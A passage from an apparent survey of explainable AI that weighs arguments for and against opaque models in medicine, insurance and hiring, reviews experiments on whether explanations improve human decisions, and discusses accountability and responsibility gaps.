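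Hatherley and colleagues add that designers would have a reason to build interpretable systems even if doctors' preference for them were mere prejudice. This argument depends on doctors having that preference, which training or experience might change. Their claim that doctors may be right to want interpretable systems doesn't depend on it.

Hatherley and colleagues reject the idea that accuracy should always take priority, but they don't ask hospitals to give up opaque models. London likewise rejects a blanket preference for simplicity. If a hospital had measured how patients fared under both kinds of model, the two sides should agree on which to use. Without that evidence, London would start from the more accurate model, while Hatherley and colleagues think it is often uncertain in advance which model would benefit patients more.

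### Correcting mistakes

Buijsman also argues that institutions need reasons to correct their mistakes, and that a procedure that corrects mistakes has better outcomes in the long run. A person may accept every fact in her record and still object to the reasoning. Suppose an insurer rejects a claim for water damage because the policy excludes floods. If the insurer tells the claimant this, she can reply that a burst pipe is not a flood. If it gives her only a score, she doesn't know what reasoning to dispute.

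In 2021, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer proposed a framework that lets the person a decision is about suggest a different decision rule and test it against the one in use. Buijsman replies that with an opaque model nobody knows exactly where the existing rule's boundaries lie, so it is hard to say how the alternative differs or why it would be better. Pointing to another model that happens to give the desired result doesn't show that the first one made a mistake.

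The argument is less convincing for developers, who can sometimes work out the cause of an error from the outputs alone. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the similar shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose, and even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a precise repair, because the main remedy is to retrain the model on different data. Researchers can now find and alter some of the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, though the results are not always predictable. Buijsman concedes that the hope for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking.

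He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results after all these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it. Someone who still objects must reject the first step and hold that something besides outcomes matters. For example, many people think a court should hear a defendant's side even if the verdict would be the same without it.

### Whether machines face a double standard

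People can't fully explain their own decisions either. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. A hospital that accepts a consultant's opinion despite this seems to apply a double standard if it rejects an equally accurate model for being opaque. Doctors also accept drugs whose mechanisms nobody understands, which supports the same conclusion.

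Hatherley and colleagues regard this as a powerful objection to banning opaque systems. But the objection doesn't show that interpretable systems have no advantages over opaque ones. Theunissen and Browning find that many models differ in relevant ways from other medical technologies, because they are used for a second opinion on the diagnosis itself, rely on relationships that no doctor would think to look for, and can't distinguish relevant patterns from coincidences.

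The comparison with drugs also confuses how a treatment works with why it was chosen for a particular patient. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she can say why she prescribed it, citing the patient's symptoms and the trials. Someone who asks why a model recommended lithium for this patient wants reasons like these.

Buijsman responds to the comparison between AI and people by arguing that people's explanations are useful even when they are imperfect. When a doctor gives reasons for a diagnosis, colleagues can check whether those reasons are good and whether they support the diagnosis. He suspects that people explain themselves when the stakes are high because doing so improves decisions, since they would be unlikely to make the effort otherwise.

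The dispute therefore depends on what explanations are for. If an explanation must describe what caused a decision, people often fail to give one too, and it is unfair to demand more of a model. If it must give others something to examine and challenge, people can usually provide one, but a model that outputs only a score can't. A language model can give reasons when asked, so it could meet the second demand even if those reasons don't describe how it reached its answer. Consistency might also require institutions to ask more of people. If a recruiter's stated reasons can hide a prejudice, an employer should compare her decisions across groups, as it would a model's.

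### Explaining the decision instead of the model

The philosopher Scott Robbins proposed in 2019 that a decision should be explained, but that the person or machine that made it need not be. Müller describes the aim of current research similarly. He says the goal is for people who use an AI system to explain the decisions they based on it, and that nobody expects the system to account for its own reasoning.

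Robbins argued that to judge whether a decision rests on acceptable considerations, people have to know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they already know, they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues disagree, because people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much weight each should have. For example, a law school might decide to admit students based only on their college grades and entrance exam scores, then use machine learning to find the best way to combine them.

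This reply is a good defense of machine learning, but a weaker defense of opaque models. With only two inputs, the law school could plot every possible result on a chart and read off the rule. The problem is more serious for a network that works from thousands of pixels, because nobody could list in advance which combinations of pixels are acceptable reasons for a diagnosis.

Buijsman avoids the problem by changing what the model does. He recommends keeping its output separate from the content of the final decision, so that a person can explain the decision without mentioning the model. For instance, a model might suggest which tests a patient needs, and a doctor would then interpret the results and make the diagnosis.

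His clearest example is a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues described. A model scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee assesses every other claim without help from the model, told only that it is complicated and needs human attention. Employees pay many of these claims too. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims, the model approves 700, and employees pay 120 of the other 300. Each of the 180 rejections comes from a person who can give reasons for it. The only final mistake the model can make is to pay a claim that the insurer should have refused, and the insurer can estimate how often this happens by checking a sample of the 700.

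The arrangement has some weaknesses. An employee who knows that she never sees easy claims may be more suspicious of the claims she does see. The model may also send some groups' claims for assessment more often, so that people in those groups wait longer for the same money, and no employee could explain why. The insurer would have to compare referral rates across groups to find out whether this was happening.

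It also depends on one of the model's possible answers being harmless to everyone who might complain. A claimant has no reason to contest a payment, but if a model automatically released low-risk defendants, a victim might want to know why. When people compete for something scarce, such as interview places, a favourable decision for one person is part of the reason for another's rejection.

### Justification in place of explanation

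Organ transplants are an extreme case of such competition, and Babic and colleagues use them to argue that people should ask for a justification instead of an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. In one example, John gives blood because he thinks he has caught a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

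They compare justification with an appeal. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved her. Similarly, they argue, an institution can justify using an opaque model by showing that it distributes expected benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way, which may involve defending the process, the outcomes or both. They think people have to do this moral reasoning themselves rather than leave it to a program.

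Babic and colleagues think that demanding a justification for each prediction in high-speed financial trading would make no sense, but that patients may have a right to one when a system distributes scarce medical care. For decisions between these extremes, an institution might give a justification only on request.

In Babic and colleagues' main test case, 100 patients are waiting for a kidney. The 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, and the 50 black patients are in their twenties and in good health. The model puts all the white patients first. Tom, a black patient in 57th place, asks why. Need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life are all relevant to the answer, but race should never be. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how Tom's place could be justified, though they consider the possibility that a fair random draw produced the queue.

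A random draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so chance is not a believable defence here. A rule that treated the sickest patients first, without using race, would produce the same queue as a rule that put white patients first. Only the first rule might be defensible, so anyone who wants to justify Tom's place has to find out which one the model follows. They could do this without examining the model's internals, for example by changing only Tom's race and running it again, but the result would still be a what-if explanation.

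The comparison with appeals has the same limit. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge, so the real cause of a decision is relevant when it shows that the stated reasons were a pretext. A trial judge also states her own reasons, whereas someone else has to write the reasons for an opaque model's decision. Babic and colleagues recognise that an institution might use justifications merely to placate people.

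Another of their examples is a simple, transparent program that allocates organs fairly except that it lowers a patient's chance by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust this program even though everyone can understand it, so understanding is not enough for trust. Understanding does help people find the unfair rule, however. Suppose 10 of 2,000 patients drive such a car and each would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of a transplant. The rule lowers this to 45 per cent, so the ten together would receive half a transplant fewer on average. Nobody would notice so small a difference in the outcomes, but anyone who read the program would see the rule immediately.

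Explanation and justification therefore seem to work better together. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, against critics of post hoc explanations, that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. An approximation might still miss the sports car, so an institution with so much at stake would need a more exact check of what its model uses.

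### What each position permits and forbids

| Position | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|
| London | An opaque model that tests better than the alternatives | Preferring a simpler, less accurate model without evidence that patients benefit |
| Krishnan | An opaque model that is reliable and fair in its outcomes | Relying on a model whose outcomes show discrimination |
| Durán and Jongsma | Believing the output of an opaque model with good reliability indicators | Treating reliability alone as enough reason to act |
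| Hatherley and colleagues | A less accurate model, if people will use it better | Choosing a model on accuracy alone |
| Robbins | A decision that has acceptable reasons, whoever or whatever made it | A decision that needs reasons but has none |
| Buijsman | An opaque model that supports a decision people can explain without it | In most cases, having people merely check an opaque model's decisions |
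| Babic and colleagues | An opaque model that is reliable and morally justified | A model without a moral justification, even if it is transparent |

These positions differ least on autonomous systems. Blackman reviewed the published arguments in medicine and found a compelling case against opaque systems that are autonomous, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

They differ more about a model such as Epic's, whose alert is close to the diagnosis the doctor has to make. London would ask whether the model identifies sepsis better than the alternatives. Buijsman would prefer a model that helps the doctor choose tests, unless the hospital could show that the alerts improve its final decisions. Babic and colleagues would expect the hospital to defend its alert threshold, including how many missed sepsis cases it accepts in exchange for fewer false alarms.

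## Comprehensibility and whether explanations improve decisions

Buijsman's argument works only if explanations help people tell good advice from bad. In several experiments, users liked the explanations or understood the model better after reading them, but did not make better decisions.

### Liking, predicting and deciding

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, list satisfaction, users' mental models and performance among the established measures of an explanation. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure. Participants fill in a questionnaire about how much they like the explanation or trust the system, often on a scale from 1 to 7. To test users' mental models, researchers can show them a new case, ask them to predict the system's output, and compare their prediction with the actual output. To test whether an explanation improves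 decisions, researchers need cases with known answers and a comparison group that gets the same advice without the explanation. Without that group, any gain may come from the advice alone.

The explanations people prefer may not be the ones they understand best or perform best with. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten et al., 2024) cites a study in which lay people preferred visual explanations to written ones but had difficulty interpreting them correctly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

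Even the share of right decisions can mislead, because people can raise it by following a good model blindly. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two shares:

relative AI reliance = (wrong answers that the person corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first answers that met right advice)

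relative self-reliance = (right answers that the person kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers that met wrong advice)

These two shares correspond to p and q in the earlier formula for a doctor's right decisions, a + pm + qd. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. An explanation that improves people's judgement should raise at least one share without lowering the other.

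### Simple models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The first had 1,250 participants in the United States. Some saw a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, while others saw one that used eight features. Half of each group could also see the weight of every feature. Another group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment in the experiment, so only the presentation differed.

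Participants practiced on 10 apartments and then worked through 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

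The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with prices closer to the US median. In a third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had overwhelmed people and distracted them from the strange layout. To test this, they added a note in the fourth experiment pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

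So a person who can predict a model's output won't necessarily notice when it is wrong. The participants were lay people, and in the first experiment they received $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to study the weights. A professional with more at stake might use the weights better.

### Fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them a bonus for each right answer. Everyone received advice from a model, and for half of them LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced the model. The results below leave out one participant who failed a check.

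| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Right after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The model was 86 per cent accurate, and Buijsman cites the drop from 55.5 to 53.9 per cent as evidence that accurate advice can fail to improve decisions. But the researchers deliberately chose the 16 reviews so that the model's advice was wrong for half of them. Participants who always followed it would have scored 50 per cent, worse than either figure. The drop therefore doesn't show what people would do with advice that was right 86 per cent of the time.

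The selection does make it possible to compare how people treated right and wrong advice. People shown highlighted words corrected more of their own mistakes, although this result was of borderline statistical significance. They weren't significantly better or worse at resisting wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points after the advice, while the other group's fell by about 1.6 points. The difference between these changes was significant, but the difference in final accuracy was not.

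The hypothetical doctor from earlier gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right alone, and her opaque model gets 90 right. If she treated its advice as the participants treated theirs, she would get about 83.0 right without explanations and 84.4 with them, which is still fewer than the model alone.

### Results across many studies

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), suggests that the typical benefit is small. It combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people chose the right answer. Each effect is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

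People who received advice with explanations did better than people who received no help, by an average of 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who received the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation were ten percentage points, advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about five points, and the explanations would account for less than one of those points.

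Even this may be too high, because the less reliable studies reported larger benefits.

| Risk of bias in the study | Effect of adding explanations to advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05, not statistically significant |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the studies at high risk of bias, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Haag also found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions such as SHAP, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately helpful or harmful. Haag excluded experiments in which people received explanations afterwards to help them with later tasks, so explanations may have benefits that these studies couldn't detect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI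 synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to such learning.

Newer experiments give similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow advice more often without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Following advice more often raises appropriate reliance if the advice is usually right.

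*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in a visual reasoning task, most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, and the additional forms of support did not differ significantly from one another. Automating only selected cases would have done better. The insurer that lets a model pay easy claims and sends the rest to employees divides the work in a similar way.

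Language models raise the same concern, because they can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

### Telling people how accurate the model is

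People may learn more from a model's accuracy than from an explanation of its reasoning. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews and separates reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from failing to recognise when the AI is more likely to be right than the person. Highlighting words as an explanation and stating the model's accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was smaller when the accuracy was stated. One possible reason is that the statement told people how often the advice was right, which highlighted words can't show.

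People adjust only roughly to a model's stated accuracy. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people who were told that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, and people who were told it was 60 per cent accurate agreed 75 per cent of the time. Experience with the model had a somewhat larger effect. After feedback halfway through, agreement settled at about 75 per cent if the model had been right 55 per cent of the time, and at 85 to 90 per cent if it had always been right.

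### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of thinking about a task against the likely benefit, and follow advice without checking it if checking doesn't seem worth the effort. On this view, an explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough that people choose to do it.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a right answer is worth V points, the advice is right with probability r, and effort has a cost in the same points. Suppose also that anyone who solves the task or checks the advice ends up with the right answer. If solving costs s and checking costs c, the expected results are

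follow without checking: rV

solve the task alone: V − s

check with the explanation: V − c.

Checking is therefore best when c is lower than both s, the effort of solving the task, and (1 − r)V, the loss the person can expect from following the advice blindly. In the examples below, the advice is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Situation | Follow | Solve | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
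| Easy task: V = 10, s = 1, c = 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | Solve or check |
| Hard task, difficult explanation: V = 10, s = 6, c = 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | Follow |
| Hard task, easy explanation: V = 10, s = 6, c = 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 | Check |
| Hard task, difficult explanation, higher stakes: V = 40, s = 6, c = 5 | 32 | 34 | 35 | Check |

In the first row, the task is so easy that the explanation saves no effort. In the second, checking the AI's advice takes less effort than solving the task, but the person still does better by following the advice without checking it.

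Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people over-relied equally with and without explanations. When it was harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially if they were easier to understand. In another study, people over-relied less when a right answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with hard mazes.

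A maze suits this approach unusually well because finding the way out can take a long time, but anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. Few explanations of a diagnosis or a hiring score can be checked as clearly.

### How well the theory fits other results

The theory fits many of the disappointing results. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite reading tests in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as checking the passage. They also cite a task in which people estimated the calories in a meal. The explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, which were about as hard to judge as the total.

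The hotel reviews are a harder case. Highlighted words show what influenced the model, but they don't prove that a review is fake. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites evidence that people judge at most 62 per cent of such reviews correctly on their own. They can read the explanation quickly but can't reliably check it, so the theory correctly predicts that it won't help them reject wrong advice. The theory doesn't explain why participants in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues accepted more of the correct advice. Perhaps the highlighted words taught some of them what to look for, but the result was too close to the threshold for statistical significance to tell.

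People also need some knowledge of the subject to check an explanation. In 2021, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin compared several kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and identifying the type of forest on a piece of land. Many explanations had none of the desired effects when participants knew little about the subject. Feature contributions did better on the more familiar task, but counterfactuals didn't seem to help people match their trust to the model's accuracy.

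A deliberate choice to save effort doesn't explain the apartment experiments as fully. People who saw the weights could have ignored them without any extra effort, yet they noticed fewer mistakes than people who didn't see the weights. The weights seem to have distracted people from the apartments, which suggests that an explanation can do harm even when people try to use it. The note about unusual layouts may have helped because it took little effort to read and directed people to the problem.

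The theory implies that people have little reason to check advice that is nearly always right. This agrees with an experiment in which recruiters made less effort when they had a more accurate system. So a good model can leave people badly prepared for its rare mistakes, and an institution can't solve this just by adding a clearer explanation.

### Leaving some of the work to the person

Some researchers have tried to make blind agreement harder instead of making checking easier. Cognitive forcing functions require people to think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait to see it. In the experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, these features reduced over-reliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. People disliked them, so a hospital that chose software by user satisfaction might reject the version that led to the best decisions.

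Partial explanations work in a similar way. The system shows some of its reasons and leaves the person to work out the rest. A navigation tool might show the first half of a route, so the driver has to look at the map to judge whether the rest makes sense. A partial explanation takes more effort to read, but it makes it harder to mistake a complete-looking answer for a correct one. The benefit depends on whether the person can supply the missing part. Someone who can't may accept the recommendation with less information.

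The system could also let users influence which reasons appear. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, cite a study in which people over-relied on the AI less when they could contribute to the explanation. For example, a doctor might tell the system that she is worried about bleeding, so that it leaves out facts unrelated to that risk.

In 2023, Miller proposed a larger change, which he called evaluative AI. He argued that systems should give people the evidence for and against each option they are considering, instead of starting with a recommendation. People would decide which possibilities to examine, and the system would help them test their ideas.

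For the hypothetical patient who had bowel surgery, a display might look like this.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Fever, low blood pressure, raised lactate | No bacteria found in the blood so far |
| Internal bleeding | Recent surgery, low blood pressure, raised lactate | Steady haemoglobin level |

The facts that appear in both rows don't help distinguish between the two causes, but they show that the patient may be seriously ill. The doctor still has to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. For instance, haemoglobin may not fall immediately after bleeding starts.

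An ordinary explanation supports only the model's answer, so a doctor who doubts that answer has to work out the case against it herself. Evaluative AI makes this easier by showing evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. But this evidence takes longer to read than a single recommendation, and the person may weigh it badly. If a model is much more accurate than its users, withholding its recommendation could lead to more mistakes. The designer also decides what evidence to show and could steer people by leaving some out.

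In *Dissenting Explanations*, participants judged 20 hotel reviews, and some saw an explanation that gave reasons against the model's prediction. These explanations reduced over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy. The task had only two possible answers, and participants still saw a prediction, so the result supports showing an opposing case more than it supports removing the recommendation.

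### Models that people can follow in full

Another way to help people check a result is to use an interpretable model. The warehouse screen is already such a model, and the employer could write it as a short list of rules:

1. If the applicant has no licence, reject.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has experience, invite.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has passed the skills test, invite.
4. Otherwise, reject.

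A points score can express the same policy. A licence is worth two points, experience and the test are worth one each, and an applicant needs three points for an invitation.

| Applicant has | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | Rejected |
| Experience and the test | 2 | Rejected |
| Licence only | 2 | Rejected |
| Licence and experience | 3 | Invited |
| Licence and the test | 3 | Invited |
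| All three | 4 | Invited |

The rejected applicant can use the score to answer all three kinds of question. Without a licence she can't get more than two points, which explains the rejection. With a licence alone she would still be one point short, so she would also need experience or the test. She can work out the result of any other change by adding up the points. She can also see that career gaps don't matter, because the score gives them no points.

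Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should use models like this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. One of her arguments is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original model.

This is a strong objection to approximations such as LIME, but not to sufficient reasons, which are exact about a single case. The points score still has an advantage over a single sufficient reason because it shows the whole calculation.

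Rudin also expects interpretable models to lose little accuracy. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. The evidence for this is strongest for tabular data, where several comparisons have found interpretable models about as accurate as opaque ones. In the apartment experiments, the model with two features was almost as accurate as the one with eight, even after the researchers rounded its weights to make them easier to read. Both models were linear, so this shows that leaving out features can reduce accuracy only slightly, but not that a simple model can replace a neural network.

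Image models are harder to explain because one pixel means very little by itself. A doctor can interpret a column in a patient's record, such as age or lactate, but it takes many steps of calculation to get from the pixels of a scan to something like a tumour. Deep networks are very good at finding such patterns, and a short list of rules about individual pixels could not replace them.

Text falls between the two. *Dissenting Explanations* cites a linear model that classified about 87 per cent of hotel reviews correctly, far more than people did. Its formula is a simple sum, but a sum over thousands of words would be too long to count as interpretable. Tasks that depend on context, such as summarising a patient's history, are much harder to reduce to such a sum. The type of data therefore gives an institution only a rough idea of what it would lose by choosing an interpretable model, so it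 should test both kinds of model on its own task.

People may also use an interpretable model badly, as the apartment experiments show. Such a model may mainly help auditors and developers, who have time to study its rules, whereas a doctor in a hurry might overlook an unfair rule.

### What affected people ask to know

Schmude and colleagues let people ask their own questions instead of giving them a ready-made explanation. They interviewed 24 people recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex that housed mainly retirees. Each person considered either an algorithm that predicted job prospects or a health wristband for older people, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. Participants had two 15-minute periods to ask questions, which a researcher answered in person. In the second, they could also use a list of sample questions.

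People asked about the data, the system's technical details, how staff would use it, and the context in which it would operate. Their questions depended partly on how dangerous they thought it was. Those who saw low risks were more interested in how the system worked. Those who saw high risks asked why an institution wanted it and who was behind it, which an account of the features and their weights would not have told them.

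Participants became more confident after getting answers, but they still struggled to find the information they needed and to judge how well they understood it. Some tried to rely on someone else's understanding instead. This can be sensible if that person is an independent expert who has examined the system, but it offers little protection if people rely on the institution that wants to use it. The study was small. Its participants were also deciding whether a system should be adopted, and people who had just been refused a job might ask different questions.

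Ahn and Alikhani asked lay people to rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as loan refusals and medical diagnoses. Some styles compared the person with someone who had received the opposite result, with their own past or with a hypothetical version of themselves. Others listed all the causes or described similar cases. The comparisons were not the most popular or the easiest to understand overall, and preferences varied with the person and the situation. Participants rated explanations in written scenarios, so the results don't show which style would help people decide or appeal. But they count against using counterfactual comparisons as the standard explanation for everyone.

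A short explanation can be much more useful than a complete one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that shows a rejected loan applicant a SHAP chart of the 100 most important features, when she would have got the loan with $200 more income. If she wants to know how to get a loan, she can ignore nearly all of the chart. But Martens and colleagues also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?" Knowing about the $200 answers only the first question. To answer the second, the bank would have to show that the facts its model uses indicate whether she can repay.

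## Accountability and when an explanation is owed

A bank can explain a rejection by telling the applicant she needed $200 more income, but if that is false, she may have nobody to complain to. Accountability requires more than information. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

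In this example the bank is the actor, and the forum could be an ombudsman, a data protection authority or a court. The applicant can question the bank and judge its answers, but she usually can't impose consequences. An explanation helps her hold the bank to account only if she can take it to someone who can impose them. Publishing its whole formula would make the bank transparent, but it still wouldn't be accountable if it answered to nobody.

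### Why "the system said so" is not an answer

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes several Dutch childcare benefits cases in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families. The authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so", and they could give no further explanation.

That answer names a cause of the decision but gives the family no reason to accept the decision. It also directs their questions to a program that can't answer them or face any consequences. The agency has to defend its choices to use the tool and to act on its output in this case.

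Górski compares a bank that buys credit scores with a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but the law doesn't require them to follow one, and a judge can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. A bank could meet the same standard without understanding the score's formula. It might say that one in five past borrowers with a similar score failed to repay, and that nothing in this applicant's file suggested she was an exception, both of which a forum can test.

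*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) points out that developers and users of AI sometimes use its opacity to evade liability. It adds that companies have an incentive to build useful explanations for their customers, such as doctors or landlords, but not for the patients and tenants who might use those explanations against the customers.

### The dispute over responsibility gaps

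In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it. When a machine learns its behaviour from data, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do and its operator may be unable to control it. Suppose a hospital's model misses a case of sepsis because of a pattern nobody knew it had learned. If the developer tested the model carefully, the hospital followed the instructions, and the doctor had no reason to doubt the score, all three seem to have an excuse.

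Critics reply that people chose to use a system they couldn't fully predict and can answer for taking that risk. This is convincing if they could have foreseen and avoided the danger. If everyone took reasonable care, the missed case may be an accident for which nobody deserves blame, like those that happened in medicine before AI.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating blame and accountability as the same thing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separated them in 2021, when they divided the responsibility gap into several problems. A hospital that did nothing wrong can still explain to a regulator why it used a model, how it checked the model and what it will change. The law can also make someone pay without finding fault. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of US product liability, under which a person injured by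 a badly designed product can recover damages however the manufacturer arrived at the design. This closes the gap in compensation, but the injured person may never learn what went wrong.

Institutions can also fill a gap in responsibility by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A rule that the doctor always answers for the diagnosis could put her in this position. It would make responsibility clear on paper, but if she gets only a score and a few seconds to consider it, she can do little except agree or guess.

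Other gaps arise from the way organisations divide their work. When a bank uses a credit agency's score to refuse a loan, the bank can say it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency can say it didn't refuse the loan. Each may fully understand its own part, but the applicant gets no answer because the agency has the information and the bank has the authority. A legal rule can fix this by giving one of them the duty to explain.

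### Three conditions for demanding an explanation

Explanations take time that people could spend on something else. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors generally don't. As doctors gain experience, they make fewer mistakes and their time becomes more valuable, so it is no longer worth spending on explaining every decision.

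They find that society expects a decision-maker to explain a decision under three conditions.

1. The decision affects someone else. An investor who loses her own money owes nobody an explanation, but one who loses a client's money may owe the client one.
2. It would be useful to know about an error, because someone could put it right or avoid repeating it. A casino has no reason to ask a winning roulette player why he chose his number, since it can't reclaim the money or learn anything for the next round.
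3. There is some reason to suspect an error.

Suspicion can come from what went into the decision, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon or a lender never looks at the applicant's credit report. It can come from the result, as when a self-driving car drives off an empty road. It can also come from the setting. Company directors can sometimes enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain decisions publicly and in advance, even when nothing looks wrong.

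Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that the conditions are matters of degree and that none is decisive. Weaker evidence of a mistake may be enough to demand an explanation when the injury is serious and easy to put right, and strong evidence may justify the demand even when the harm is minor. US civil courts work in roughly this way. A plaintiff must show an injury that the court could remedy, and must usually offer some evidence of wrongdoing, before the defendant has to explain.

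An explanation should let an observer work out how much a particular input influenced the result. It can list the main factors, show whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or show why two similar people got different results. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think AI systems can generally give such explanations, and recommend holding them for now to about the same standard as people.

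### A harm that nobody suspects

The requirement of suspicion causes trouble when victims can't see the harm. Suppose an employer's screening model marks down applicants from one postcode, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Of 2,000 applicants, 200 live there and are otherwise similar to the rest. The model rejects 140 of them (70 per cent) and 1,080 of the other 1,800 (60 per cent). About 20 people probably missed out on an interview because of their postcode, but every rejected applicant gets the same letter, which gives them no reason to suspect this.

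The decisions affect other people, and knowing about the error would be useful because the employer could reconsider the applications. But no applicant has reason to suspect an error. If the employer owes an explanation only to people who suspect an error, it owes none here, and without an explanation nobody will start to suspect the error.

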